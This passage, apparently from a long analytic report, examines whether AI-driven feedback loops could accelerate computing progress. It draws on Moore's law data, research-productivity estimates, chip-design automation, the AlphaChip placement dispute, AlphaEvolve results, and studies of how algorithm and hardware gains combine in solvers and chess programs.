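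The number of cores could not keep growing indefinitely either. As the last column of the table shows, heat still rises by 40 percent each generation if the clock speed and voltage stay fixed and all the transistors are in use. Specialised chips do more arithmetic for the same amount of heat. An ordinary core uses much of its energy to fetch and organise instructions, while a graphics processor applies one instruction to many numbers at once.

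Most of the recent gains in AI chips come from changes other than smaller transistors. *Moore's Law, past and future*, a post on the physicist Richard Jones's blog Soft Machines, attributes only a fraction of the H100's improvement over earlier chips to smaller transistors. Much of the rest came from more compact number formats and more efficient ways to do the arithmetic. Compact formats have a hard limit, because after the three halvings from 32 bits per number to 4, at most two more remain before each number is a single bit.

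The three Nvidia chips used for FlashAttention give a rough idea of the recent trend. Between the A100 of 2020 and the B200, announced in 2024, peak speed in the same 16-bit format rose 7.2-fold, or one doubling every 1.4 years. But the B200 joins two large pieces of silicon and the A100 has only one, so speed per piece rose 3.6-fold, or one doubling every 2.2 years. Speed per dollar also doubled every 2.2 years if a B200 costs twice as much as an A100, and every 3.2 years if it costs three times as much. For processors more broadly, Coyle and Hampton find that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly when graphics processors and cloud computing are included, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

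Forethought estimates that the total computation used for AI has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year. A 7.2-fold rise in chip speed over four years is a factor of about 1.6 a year, which accounts for about a third of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest has to come from buying more chips and running them for longer.

### New shapes and shorter wavelengths

The transistor design also had to be replaced. In the old flat design, an electrode called the gate sits on top of a channel and controls the current through it. When engineers could no longer shrink this design, they turned the channel on its side to form a fin, with the gate wrapped around it. Chips with these transistors, called finFETs, appeared around 2012. In the newest design, called gate-all-around, the gate surrounds the channel completely.

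The light that prints the patterns also reached a limit, because its wavelength restricts how small the features can be. Through the 2010s manufacturers used ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres. To print finer patterns they exposed each layer in several steps, which took longer and cost more. Extreme ultraviolet light, at 13.5 nanometres, was supposed to replace the 193-nanometre light as early as 2004, but it reached the most advanced chips only around 2020.

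Mack's figures from 2015 show how much the delay slowed the fall in the cost of a transistor. Manufacturers had kept the price of a square centimetre of finished silicon about constant for decades, but in the ten years before he wrote, it rose by around 10 percent a year. The area of a transistor shrank by about 25 percent a year over the same period, so the cost per transistor fell by about 17 percent a year instead of 25.

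Soft Machines measures transistor density by the smallest area a transistor can occupy, calculated from the spacing of its gates and wires. This is more reliable than the names of manufacturing processes, since nothing in a "5 nm" process has to measure 5 nanometres. Density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002 and grew slightly more slowly until 2009. The fin design then extended the trend for about another decade. TSMC's "2 nm" process confirms a marked slowdown, even though it introduced gate-all-around transistors.

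A 2023 industry roadmap projects one more large step around 2031, when manufacturers would stack one transistor on another and roughly double the density. After that, it includes no further shrinking, only more layers of circuits. Makers of flash memory, which stores data in phones and computers, already stack dozens of layers. Stacking offers less room for growth than shrinking because each doubling needs twice as many layers as the last, and the heat from all of them must escape through the same surface.

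### Whether the jumps sustain an exponential

Some computer scientists explain the long trend by technology jumping. On this view, each technology follows an S-curve, and companies switch to the next one as the old one starts to flatten, so they can stay on the steep part of some curve almost all the time. Exponential growth also requires the whole system to keep up, including memory, software and the number of buyers. Proponents of this view expected exponential growth to last for decades more.

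The table sets out the jumps of the chip era, with what each one saved and what it did not.

| What ran out | What replaced it | What kept growing | What stopped or slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring transistors by hand, about 1960 | Integrated circuits | Components per circuit | Nothing, though early chips cost more |
| Unused space on chips, about 1975 | Smaller transistors and larger chips | Components per chip | Yearly doubling |
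| Lower voltages, about 2004 | Several cores | Work completed in a given time | Clock speed, and speed on single tasks |
| Heat budget of ordinary cores | Graphics processors and specialised chips | Arithmetic on large blocks of numbers | Programs that cannot be split up |
| Flat transistors, about 2012 | Fins, then gate-all-around | Density | Rate of shrinking, since about 2020 |
| 193-nanometre light, about 2020 | Extreme ultraviolet light | Density | Constant cost per area |
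| Shrinking, in the 2030s | More layers (planned) | Transistors per area of chip | Transistor size |

Some measure kept growing after every jump, so the view is right that a limit in one technology need not stop progress. But the measure that grew often changed, as it did with spreadsheets, and a trend assembled from different measures is weak evidence of lasting exponential growth. Taken alone, each measure in the table eventually grew more slowly: components per chip from 1975, speed on single tasks from around 2005, and density after 2002 and again around 2020.

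Steady exponential growth would also require equal gains at equal intervals, and the density data suggest smaller gains at longer intervals.

A rival explanation relates cost to production instead of time. In Scientific American's *Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics*, Walden Rhines, then head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, argues that the cost of a switch falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. His chart covers mechanical switches, vacuum tubes and chips. On this account, the technology is almost irrelevant, and costs will keep falling by whatever means engineers find.

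The relationship yields exponential progress over time only while production grows exponentially. The direction of cause is also unclear, since lower costs lead people to buy more switches. Rhines counts both memory cells and logic transistors, and over twenty years memory's share of the total rose from half to 99.6 percent. Memory was also getting cheaper faster than logic, so the average cost could keep falling while progress in logic slowed.

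### Eighteen times as many researchers

A steady trend in density could come from a constant research effort or from a growing one. Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured which it was in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). They added up the research spending of the main chip makers and their equipment suppliers, then divided the total by the pay of highly educated workers. The result is an "effective number of researchers", the number of people the money could have hired, so rising salaries don't count as extra effort.

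Doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many effective researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020, *American Economic Review*). Density grew by about 35 percent a year throughout, so growth per researcher, which Bloom and colleagues call research productivity, fell by 6.8 percent a year, to about an eighteenth of its initial level.

These figures also give a value for β. In the growth equation, growth per researcher is proportional to S^(−β), so β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology improves. For chips, this is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. The totals are consistent with this value. At 6.8 percent a year, an 18-fold decline in research productivity takes about 42 years, during which density doubles about 21 times. With a β of 0.2, the same percentage gain requires about 15 percent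 more researchers after each doubling, which compounds to roughly 18 times as many after 21 doublings.

This record can be read as exhaustion or as unusual success, depending on the comparison. Ideas have become much harder to find since the 1970s, and a company that kept its research staff constant would have fallen far behind Moore's law. But the difficulty has grown very slowly relative to what the research achieved, because an 18-fold increase in research effort accompanied a more than two-million-fold increase in density.

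Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity in the American economy as a whole has fallen by 5.1 percent a year since the 1930s, more slowly than in chips. But the economy's productivity also grew far more slowly. With growth of 1.5 percent a year, β would be 5.1/1.5, or 3.4, about seventeen times the value for chips. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so fast because the industry expanded its research so much that it advanced further than other industries and used up more ideas.

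The paper also tests whether technology jumping lets the whole economy escape diminishing returns. If inventors could offset diminishing returns in each product line by opening new ones, from steam power to semiconductors to gene editing, a constant number of researchers should have produced constant growth. Instead, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while growth stayed level or declined, so new technologies kept growth going only with ever more people working on them.

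### How far to trust a β of 0.2

Davidson and colleagues get low thresholds for explosive growth largely because βH is so small, so the reliability of this number matters. If researchers duplicate each other's work, the true β is below 0.2, but the extra researchers that automation provides would duplicate work too. The two corrections cancel, so the benefit of more research remains five to one.

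The recent slowdown is more serious. If the doubling time of density rises from two years to three over a decade while research effort keeps growing by 6.8 percent a year, effort doubles, the growth rate falls by a third, and research productivity falls to about a third of what it was. Density grows about 18-fold over the same decade, so β would be nearly 0.4, which would double the share of hardware research that AI has to automate before growth can accelerate. The estimate also depends on how chip progress is measured. Speed on single tasks has improved much less than density since 2005, so a β based on it would be higher. One based on matrix arithmetic might be lower.

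The estimate also credits chip researchers with all of the progress, although software for designing chips, better lasers and purer materials contributed as well. Let X be the level of some other technology that helped, with a spillover of φ. Density then grows at a steady rate only if

β × (growth of density) = (growth of research effort) + φ × (growth of X)

If X improved as fast as the chips and φ was 0.2, the true β is close to 0.4. A forecast that combines a βH of 0.2 with a large spillover from existing tools therefore counts the contribution of those tools twice. In the earlier example, spillovers of 0.5 gave a loop strength of 1.25. If software had contributed that much to chip research all along, and had improved as fast as the chips, βH would be about 0.7 and loop strength only 0.36. This double counting does not occur for help that chip research never had in the period Bloom and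 colleagues studied, such as AI systems that take over the work of engineers.

The β of 0.2 for density comes from a period in which replacement technologies arrived in time, so it includes the gains they made possible. Flat transistors, 193-nanometre light and voltage reduction each became very hard to push further near the end, and an engineer restricted to one of them would have faced a much higher β. Applying 0.2 to the coming decades means assuming that equally good replacements will keep arriving, including after 2031, when the industry's own roadmap shows no smaller transistor.

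## Computers that help to design computers

Since the 1970s, engineers have used each generation of computers to design the next, so some of the progress credited to chip researchers came from software running on earlier chips. Chip design is the longest-running loop that resembles the one Good imagined, although people have always been part of it. In about fifty years, it has produced steady rather than runaway growth.

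### How software took over the steps of design

In the 1960s, engineers calculated a circuit's behaviour by hand or built a test version from separate parts. Draughtsmen drew the layout and cut it into sheets of red film. A camera then shrank the pattern to make the masks, one stencil for each layer of the chip. Software took over these jobs one at a time.

| Step | Earlier method | When software took over |
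|---|---|---|
| Predicting a circuit's behaviour | Hand calculation and test circuits | 1970s, with the program SPICE |
| Drawing the layout | Pencil, knife and film | 1970s for drawing, 1980s for automatic placement and wiring |
| Checking the layout against the factory's rules | Inspection of large plots by eye | From the 1970s |
| Choosing and connecting logic gates | Diagrams drawn by engineers | Late 1980s, with logic synthesis |
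| Working out the shapes on the masks | A plain copy of the layout | From the late 1990s |

SPICE, a program from the University of California, Berkeley, calculates the voltages and currents in a circuit at successive instants, so an engineer can find a mistake before paying for a chip that can't be repaired. Logic synthesis works more like the compilers in the matrix multiplication example. The engineer describes in text what the circuit should do, and a program selects the gates.

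In their 1980 textbook, Carver Mead and Lynn Conway presented a method that expressed a factory's many rules about widths and spacings as multiples of a single length. Designers no longer had to know the details of each factory, and programmers had fewer rules to build into their tools. In *Engines of Progress*, Spencer and Seitz (1997) describe the resulting division of labour. Seitz compares the factory to a printer, who uses the same paper whatever the photograph shows. He also calculates that a plot of a whole chip, at a scale where one page covers a quarter of a millimetre, would fill 6,400 pages.

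Mask software improves manufacturing as well as design. Light blurs shapes that are smaller than its wavelength, so the software distorts the shapes on the mask until the blurred image matches the intended pattern. These corrections helped manufacturers keep using 193-nanometre light while they waited for extreme ultraviolet.

All of these tools face a larger job with each generation. Suppose a new generation doubles both the number of transistors on a chip and the speed of the designers' computers. If the time needed to check a layout is proportional to the number of transistors, the check takes as long as before. If doubling the transistors triples the work, the check takes 1.5 times as long, and after ten generations about 58 times as long. Faster computers may therefore only keep up with the chips they help to design, and any further speedup has to come from better algorithms. ITRS's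 *Design* (2001), a chapter of the semiconductor industry's shared technology roadmap, notes that manufacturing runs into physical limits, while design runs into problems too large to solve exactly. Design tools therefore rely on approximate methods.

### The design productivity gap

By the mid-1990s, chipmakers feared that their engineers could not keep up. Spencer, of the research consortium SEMATECH, estimated that chip complexity was growing about 60 percent a year and designers' productivity about 20 percent. At those rates, design teams would have to double in size every 2.4 years and grow tenfold in eight.

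According to *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (Foster, 2013), the chip industry was warned in 1997 that manufacturing capability was growing by 40 percent a year and design productivity by only 20 percent, but it never felt the effects of this gap. Figures that the research firm Gartner/Dataquest prepared for the 2001 roadmap suggest why.

| Year | Change in method | Gates per designer per year | Increase |
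|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Logic synthesis from text descriptions | 4,000 | |
| 1993 | In-house placement and wiring tools | 5,550 | 39% |
| 1995 | "Tall-thin" engineers, who handle several stages of a design | 9,090 | 64% |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 40,000 | 340% |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 | 39% |
| 2001 | Linked tools from description to layout | 91,000 | 64% |

Until 1995, productivity grew by 18 percent a year, close to the rate in SEMATECH's warning. From 1995 to 2001, it grew by 47 percent a year, with the largest step in 1997, the year of the warning. Over the whole period, growth averaged 33 percent a year. At that rate, if chips grew by 40 percent a year, teams had to double in size only about every thirteen years.

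Reuse accounts for 58 percent of the total improvement in productivity on a logarithmic scale. Gates reused from old designs count the same as new ones in these figures, so a large part of the gain came from avoiding repeated design work. The productivity levels are also uncertain, since a Japanese working group put the 1999 level at six times Dataquest's figure, even without reuse.

The roadmap estimates that a chip for a handheld organiser cost $15 million to design in 2001 and would have cost $342 million with the methods of 1990. The ratio, about 23, is the same as the rise in gates per designer, so the cost estimate adds no independent evidence. The $327 million difference was not an actual saving, because without the new methods companies would probably have made a simpler chip.

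Companies could also choose chips that needed less design. A chart in the ITRS shows how the contents of a chip would change if productivity rose by 42 percent with each generation, a rate labeled insufficient. If the number of transistors doubled each time, the share of a chip that a team of fixed size could design from scratch would fall to 71 percent of its previous value with each generation, and to 18 percent of its original value after five. Reused blocks and memory can fill the remaining space. A memory repeats one small cell millions of times, and for a processor with several identical cores, engineers need to design only one core.

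### Why automation produced no runaway

Automation shifted engineers' work to the steps that software could not yet do. By 2001, microprocessor teams had twice as many engineers checking designs as making them. If software had taken over all the remaining design work and none of the checking, those teams would have become only 1.5 times as productive. For products such as phones and car controls, 80 percent of the development cost went to writing the software that runs on the chip, and better hardware tools did not reduce that cost.

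By 2001, designing a gate took about 4 percent as much human labour as in 1990. Over the same years, computing became roughly 2,000 times cheaper, based on Nordhaus's estimates of how quickly its cost halved. In the earlier Amdahl's law example, where machines start with a fifth of a hardware project, the loop keeps its strength after a 2,000-fold rise in machine labour only if people are left with about 0.2 percent of the original work. By that standard, automating 96 percent was not nearly enough. Much of the extra machine labour in chip design was held up by the work people still had to do, and the 20 percent threshold for hardware research does not account for that delay.

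It is less clear that design was too small a part of the industry to matter. Design made up most of the fixed cost of a single product, routinely costing tens of millions of dollars when masks and test equipment had just reached $1 million. For the industry as a whole, however, design was a smaller share of the cost. Spencer expected a new factory to cost about $2 billion in 2000, enough to pay for more than 130 designs like the organiser chip. Intel's first factory had cost less than $5 million in 1970. Companies also invested far more in manufacturing processes than in design tools, and still did according to a later edition of the ITRS.

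The limits on what design tools could improve mattered more than the tools' cost. Even if design had been free and instant, each transistor would have been as large, slow and hot as before. Apart from mask software and manufacturing simulations, most design tools only let engineers use the transistors that factories could already make. As with a program refitted to a new chip, the most these tools can achieve rises only when the hardware improves.

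Manufacturing limits how fast chips improve in the sense that each new manufacturing process arrives only when all of its parts are ready. According to the 2001 roadmap, factories turn a finished design into chips within weeks, while design and checking take months or years. A company with faster design tools can launch a product sooner on the current process, but it still has to wait for the next one.

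Under the roadmap's targets, each designer's output would rise 98-fold between 2001 and 2016, from 1.2 million logic transistors a year to 117 million, while the time to design a new chip would fall from twelve months to nine. The industry thus expected to use nearly all of the improvement to make larger chips and very little to shorten design cycles. It planned for neither the gains nor the intervals between them to change much, which implies steady growth.

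Designers who use larger chips don't benefit proportionally, either. The roadmap cites a "Law of Observed Functionality" from consumer electronics, by which a product's usefulness grows only linearly while its number of transistors grows exponentially. It mentions similar diminishing returns for microprocessors.

Of these explanations, the pace of manufacturing best accounts for the steady rise in density, because design tools had little influence on that pace. The remaining human work better explains why design did not become almost free. AI could ease the limit set by human work by taking over checking and other engineering tasks, but it would ease the manufacturing limit only if it also helped to develop manufacturing processes.

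### AlphaChip and the dispute over its layouts

AlphaChip, a system from Google, arranges a chip's macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories. Engineers often still did this step by hand. AlphaChip places the macros one at a time on a grid. A conventional program then positions groups of smaller components, and AlphaChip receives a score based on estimated wire length, how tightly the parts are packed and how crowded the wiring is. It learns from these scores over many attempts. Its developers claimed in *Nature* in 2021 that it produced layouts in under six hours that were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics".

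Google has used AlphaChip in several generations of its AI chip, the TPU. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) report in *That Chip Has Sailed* that AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the later Trillium, and 7 in Axion, a data-centre processor. They say that AlphaChip's lead over human experts grew with each TPU generation. They don't give the total number of blocks in each chip, so it's unclear what share of the design AlphaChip did.

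Researchers led by Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng questioned the claim in a 2023 conference paper. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, later combined that paper with an unpublished study from inside Google in a broader critique. Goldie and colleagues reply that the 2023 test left out the system's main advantage, its training on other chips before it starts a new one. In one of their experiments, a version without this earlier training took 48 hours to approach the result that a version with it produced in six. They add that the 2023 test used 26 computing processes to gather experience instead of 512, stopped the training too early, and used old manufacturing technologies of 45 and 12 nanometres. *Nature* investigated the original paper and published an addendum in 2024, which Goldie and colleagues regard as upholding their work.

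Both sides have interests in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues built AlphaChip, and Kahng is the senior author of a rival placement program. Goldie and colleagues also object that Markov did not disclose his co-authorship of the unpublished study or his work for Synopsys, which sells competing tools.

The most useful evidence is a second round of tests in the revised version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), which was revised to answer these objections. The tests used the trained AlphaChip model that Google released in 2024, with twice the recommended number of training rounds, and added designs for a 7-nanometre process. The main comparison was with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and becomes less likely over time to accept changes that make it worse. Annealing achieved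 the best score on AlphaChip's own measure in six of nine cases, while AlphaChip did better than annealing on signal delays in six of nine. Human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measures in five of the six cases with large designs.

For one of the large designs, a four-core processor called BlackParrot, Cheng and colleagues also compared the computing needed.

| Method | Power (milliwatts) | Wire length (metres) | Total signal delay beyond the limit (nanoseconds) | Processor-hours |
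|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, trained by Google | 4,569 | 33.2 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 4,512 | 28.9 | 3,013 | 896 |
| Commercial program from Cadence | 4,429 | 23.1 | 356 | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 4,470 | 25.9 | 322 | Not applicable |

These results are strong evidence against the general claim that AlphaChip beats every older method, but they don't settle whether it helps Google. The company's TPU designs are secret, and a model trained on similar TPU blocks might do better on them than on open designs. In a blind test at Google in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 of 20 TPU blocks and lost on 4, and beat another on 15 and lost on 1. Goldie and colleagues also argue, plausibly, that the TPU team would not accept worse layouts to support a research paper. But licence terms prevent Google from publishing the comparison, and nobody outside the company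 can repeat it.

For the question of acceleration, the size of the difference between methods matters more than which one won. In all nine cases, AlphaChip's layouts and annealing's differed in power use by no more than about 2 percent. The gap between the best and worst methods ranged from 1 to 17 percent, with a median of about 5. Placement is one of many steps in chip design, and solving it perfectly would probably yield a modest, one-time gain.

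The tests also show a problem for any AI system that learns from a score. AlphaChip's score is quick to calculate, but it predicted the quality of the finished chip poorly. Among 30 good layouts of one design, the score's rank correlation was 0.32 with power and only 0.05 with the worst signal delay, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Goldie and colleagues responded to a similar finding in the first test by noting that language models also learn from an indirect goal, predicting the next word. Still, more searching may improve the score without improving the chip.

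### AlphaEvolve

Google's AlphaEvolve, introduced in May 2025, works on programs instead of chip layouts. Google's language model Gemini proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve therefore needs a task that a computer can score reliably, such as making a program faster while keeping its answers correct.

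Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), of Google Cloud, report that AlphaEvolve made a kernel used in training Gemini 23 percent faster, which shortened the training by 1 percent. They also report that it found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity. Google tested this rule in a simulator and then confirmed the gain across its data centres.

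A kernel that runs 23 percent faster takes 19 percent less time, so a total saving of 1 percent means the kernel had used about 5 percent of the training time. By Amdahl's law, no speedup of the kernel could have saved more than that 5 percent.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so the faster kernel for training Gemini completes a feedback loop in software. But a shorter training run does not by itself make the next AlphaEvolve better at finding kernels. Google would have to use the saved computing to build a better model, and that model would have to find gains that the old one had missed. Google has not published a measurement of either step.

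AlphaEvolve rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU. The change removed unnecessary bits and had to pass checks that the circuit still worked correctly (Google DeepMind, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Such checks suit AlphaEvolve because they give a clear answer, but they also limit it to narrow tasks where engineers have already specified exactly what the circuit must do.

### Results from 2026

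A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers now regularly use the system to design the next generation of TPUs, and that one of its circuits is part of the silicon. The system also took two days to find better rules for what a cache (a small, fast memory) should discard, work that had taken people months. These are the company's own claims. The post includes no figures for how much faster or more efficient the circuit makes the chip.

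The same post reports that Substrate, a chip-manufacturing company, used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography software several times as fast. This could affect manufacturing, the part of the loop that older design tools influenced least. But Substrate uses the extra speed to run much larger simulations, much as earlier designers used faster tools to handle larger chips. Google doesn't give the exact speedup or report any resulting improvement in a manufactured chip.

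*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives more precise figures, for calculations on data that stay encrypted throughout. On a TPU v5e, AlphaEvolve cut the time for one operation from 4,874 to 3,754 microseconds (about 1.3 times as fast) and for another from 6,340 to 5,359 (about 1.2 times as fast). For the first operation, AlphaEvolve split a block of data in two, which led the compiler to use the chip's fast registers better during one stage. That stage accounts for about two fifths of the time saved. Others can check these running times, but the gains come from using an existing chip better, not from a better chip.

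The next table converts such gains into time to compare them with the overall progress of chips. The peak speed of Nvidia's AI chips rose by a factor of about 1.6 a year between the A100 and the B200, so a gain of 1 percent equals about a week of progress. For the rows on power, the conversion assumes that each percent of power saved allows a percent more speed.

| Gain | Size | Who measured it | Equivalent chip progress |
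|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter Gemini training | 1% | Google | About a week |
| Recovered data-centre capacity | 0.7% | Google | About five days |
| Power, AlphaChip against annealing | Up to about 2%, in either direction | Cheng and colleagues | About two weeks at most |
| Power, best placement method against worst | 1% to 17% | Cheng and colleagues | One week to four months |
| AlphaEvolve's circuits in TPUs | Not published | | Unknown |

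A 1 percent saving is worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, but each of these gains happens once. To raise the growth rate of chip speed by even a tenth, AI tools would have to find improvements of about 5 percent every year, on top of what engineers achieve with existing tools.

AI could have a larger effect by shortening the design cycle. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) argues that automated systems could compare thousands of possible chip designs in weeks, where a human team needs months or years. Architects could then design for the programs people run now instead of guessing what they will run in 2028. The argument is not based on a measured reduction in the time it takes to produce a chip.

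The benefit also depends on how long the other stages take. Suppose a chip takes 36 months from the first studies to full production, and comparing designs takes nine of those months. If AI cuts the nine months to one, a new chip can follow every 28 months, and progress becomes about 1.3 times as fast. It then stays at that rate unless checking, production and the development of new manufacturing processes get faster too.

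## Software history: do algorithms and hardware multiply?

Chip-design tools carry gains from software to hardware. The effect of hardware on software has a longer record, because researchers can still run decades-old programs beside new ones. People often summarize the results as a factor of 20 from faster machines and a factor of 50 from better algorithms, for a combined factor of 1,000. Multiplying the two is usually right, but it doesn't show whether the new machines made the new algorithms more valuable.

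To find out whether gains from algorithms and hardware multiply, a researcher has to run both the old and new programs on both the old and new machines. In an invented example, the old program takes 1,000 seconds on the old machine.

| | Old machine | New machine | Speedup from the new machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old program | 1,000 seconds | 50 seconds | 20 |
| New program, if it works equally well on both | 20 seconds | 1 second | 20 |
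| New program, if it depends on the new machine | 200 seconds | 1 second | 200 |

In both cases, an engineer who replaces the machine and then the program gets a 20-fold gain and then a 50-fold gain. These always multiply to the joint gain, because the second is measured from where the first ended. The cases differ only in how long the new program takes on the old machine. If it takes 200 seconds, better software alone gives a factor of 5 and better hardware alone a factor of 20. Those factors multiply to 100, but the two improvements together give a factor of 1,000, and the extra factor of 10 is a reopened gain.

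### Linear and integer programming

Solvers are programs that find the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest schedule for an airline. In a linear program, costs and limits are proportional to the quantities in the plan. In an integer program, some quantities must also be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft. This makes the problem much harder. A solver usually splits the problem into cases, splits those again, and solves a linear program for each, so the cases form a branching tree.

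Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, review earlier comparisons by Robert Bixby, who helped create the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi. Between 1987 and 2001, computers and linear programming algorithms each became about a thousand times as fast, for a combined speedup of about a million. A model that would once have taken a year to solve took less than 30 seconds. After that, the algorithms improved more slowly. In a talk, Gurobi (2017), which makes the solver of that name, reported "little progress since 2004" in methods for linear programs.

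Integer programming kept improving for longer. Koch and colleagues collected the speedups from better software shown in the table, and the last row gives their own result. The typical speedup is the geometric mean, which suits ratios.

| Years | Solvers compared | Problems | Typical speedup | Speedup on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2007 | CPLEX 1.2 and 11.0 | 1,734 | 68 | |
| 1997–2002 | CPLEX 5.0 and 8.0 | 758 | 12 | 528 |
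| 2002–2012 | CPLEX 8.0 and 12.5 | 2,928 | 4.7 | Up to 79 |
| 2001–2020 | Best available in each period | 105 | 50 | |

Other sources give far larger numbers. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold speedup from software alone between 1991 and 2015, and Mittelmann's *Benchmarking Optimization Software* puts the historic speedup at a trillion-fold, which probably includes faster machines. Much of the disagreement may come from how sources count problems that the old solver never finished. Koch and colleagues show that they could have reported a speedup of anything from 37 to 8,125 for the same pair of old and new solvers. They get 37 by stopping every run after an hour and counting a failure as one hour, and 8,125 by waiting a day and counting a failure as a hundred days.

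For their own comparison, they took the fastest solver from around 2001 and the fastest from around 2020 for each problem, and ran both on the same modern desktop computer. Better algorithms made linear programs about 9 times as fast (12 percent a year) and integer programs about 50 times as fast (22 percent a year). In a separate test, one old solver ran about 20 times as fast on the modern computer as on a Pentium III, a processor from around 2000. Multiplying the algorithm and hardware gains gives a total speedup of about 180 times for linear programs and 1,000 times for integer programs. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 42 percent of the gain in linear programming and 57 percent in integer programming.

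These tests cover only three of the four combinations. Nobody ran the new solvers on the Pentium III, because modern 64-bit programs that use recent instructions won't run on it. The 50-fold gain may therefore include improvements that work only on new machines. Koch and colleagues also timed nine integer problems with old software on the old machine and new software on the new one. The speedups ranged from 33 to almost 44,000, with a geometric mean of about 570. That is less than 1,000, but nine selected problems with such varied speedups are weak evidence.

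Koch and colleagues think that hardware and algorithms have recently started to work against each other in integer programming. New machines mainly offer more cores, which can explore more cases in the search tree at once, but most new algorithms make the tree smaller. For one problem, the old software explored 16,768 cases and the new software only one, which leaves a second core with nothing to explore. Of 339 test problems, the old software solved two without branching and the new software solved 25. In such cases, the combined gain from hardware and algorithms should be smaller than the product of their separate gains.

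Memory had the opposite effect. In 1999, the largest linear program that Bixby's test machine could hold had about 1.7 million variables. A linear program published in 2008 had 29 million variables and needed about 256 gigabytes of memory, which few people had. A researcher solved it in 2009 by keeping much of the data on disk, but the calculation took 139 days. A later machine with ample memory and 88 cores took 16.5 hours. Koch and colleagues regard the switch to 64-bit computing, which lets a program use more than four gigabytes of memory, as the main advance in linear programming since 2001.

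Faster hardware could not have replaced the new algorithms. A standard collection of 240 problems included 149 that no old solver could solve within a day on the modern computer. The new solvers typically solved these in 104 seconds. Only 14 problems took the old solvers between two hours and a day, so a machine twelve times as fast would have brought only those 14 more under two hours.

### Satisfiability: all four combinations

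A satisfiability solver searches for true or false values for a set of variables that make a logical formula true. Engineers use these solvers for tasks such as checking chip designs. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

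| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, average | 94 | 191 |
| Old solvers, at least one succeeded | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, at least one succeeded | 124 | 198 |

Fichte and colleagues mainly compared new software on the old machine with old software on the new machine. The new software averaged 94 and the old software 80, but the combined results were equal at 124. They conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

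The same table can also show whether combining new software with new hardware brings an extra gain. In the combined results, new software alone and new hardware alone each raised the number of problems solved by a factor of 1.43. If these factors multiplied, the two together would solve 177 problems, but they solved 198. For the averages, multiplication predicts 142, but the result was 191. Both comparisons suggest that new software and new hardware each made the other more effective.

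But the number of problems solved doesn't measure speed, so it can't show whether the joint speedup from new software and new hardware exceeds the product of the separate ones. Suppose each makes solving ten times as fast, and together they make it exactly a hundred times as fast. The first factor of ten could bring 37 more problems within the time limit, and the second another 74, if twice as many problems lie in the second range of difficulty as in the first.

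The results for individual solvers don't settle the question either. MapleSat19, which won an international competition in 2019, solved the most problems on the new computer (195) but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one (77). Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern hardware. It could also be slow to start, so that 15 minutes on an old machine is too short for its methods to help.

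Programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth allow a cleaner comparison, because he wrote them in one style without tricks for particular machines. His version of an older method, which tries values and backtracks, solved 6 problems on the 1999 computer and 4 on the 2019 one. His version of a newer method, which also learns a rule from every dead end, went from 31 to 98. The newer method seems to have gained far more from the hardware. But when another program simplified the problems first, the older method gained proportionally more, rising 11-fold from 4 to 45, while the newer one rose 3.4-fold from 31 to 104.

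The experiment also leaves out some of the ways hardware could have helped most. To keep the comparison fair, Fichte and colleagues used only programs that run on a single core and gave each 512 megabytes of memory, even on a machine with 128 gigabytes.

### Chess and Go

Chess programs are rated on the Elo scale, where a player with a 100-point lead is expected to score roughly 64 percent, counting a draw as half a win. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that the best programs gained about 50 points a year over four decades. Enthusiasts commonly estimate that doubling the processor's speed adds 60 points. If speed doubles every two years, hardware would account for 30 of the 50 points gained each year. Grace estimates that hardware accounts for about half of the gain, though she calls the evidence very noisy.

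Rating lists that keep the hardware fixed isolate the contribution of software. On one of them, a 2011 version of the chess program Rybka stands 210 points above the version that led in 2006. Almost all the progress on this list between 2006 and 2013 came in one jump in 2008, with the release of Rybka 3. A Swedish list shows an even larger jump at the same time, but its organisers had also just moved to faster computers, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. Someone who looked only at the Swedish list might have credited the whole jump to hardware.

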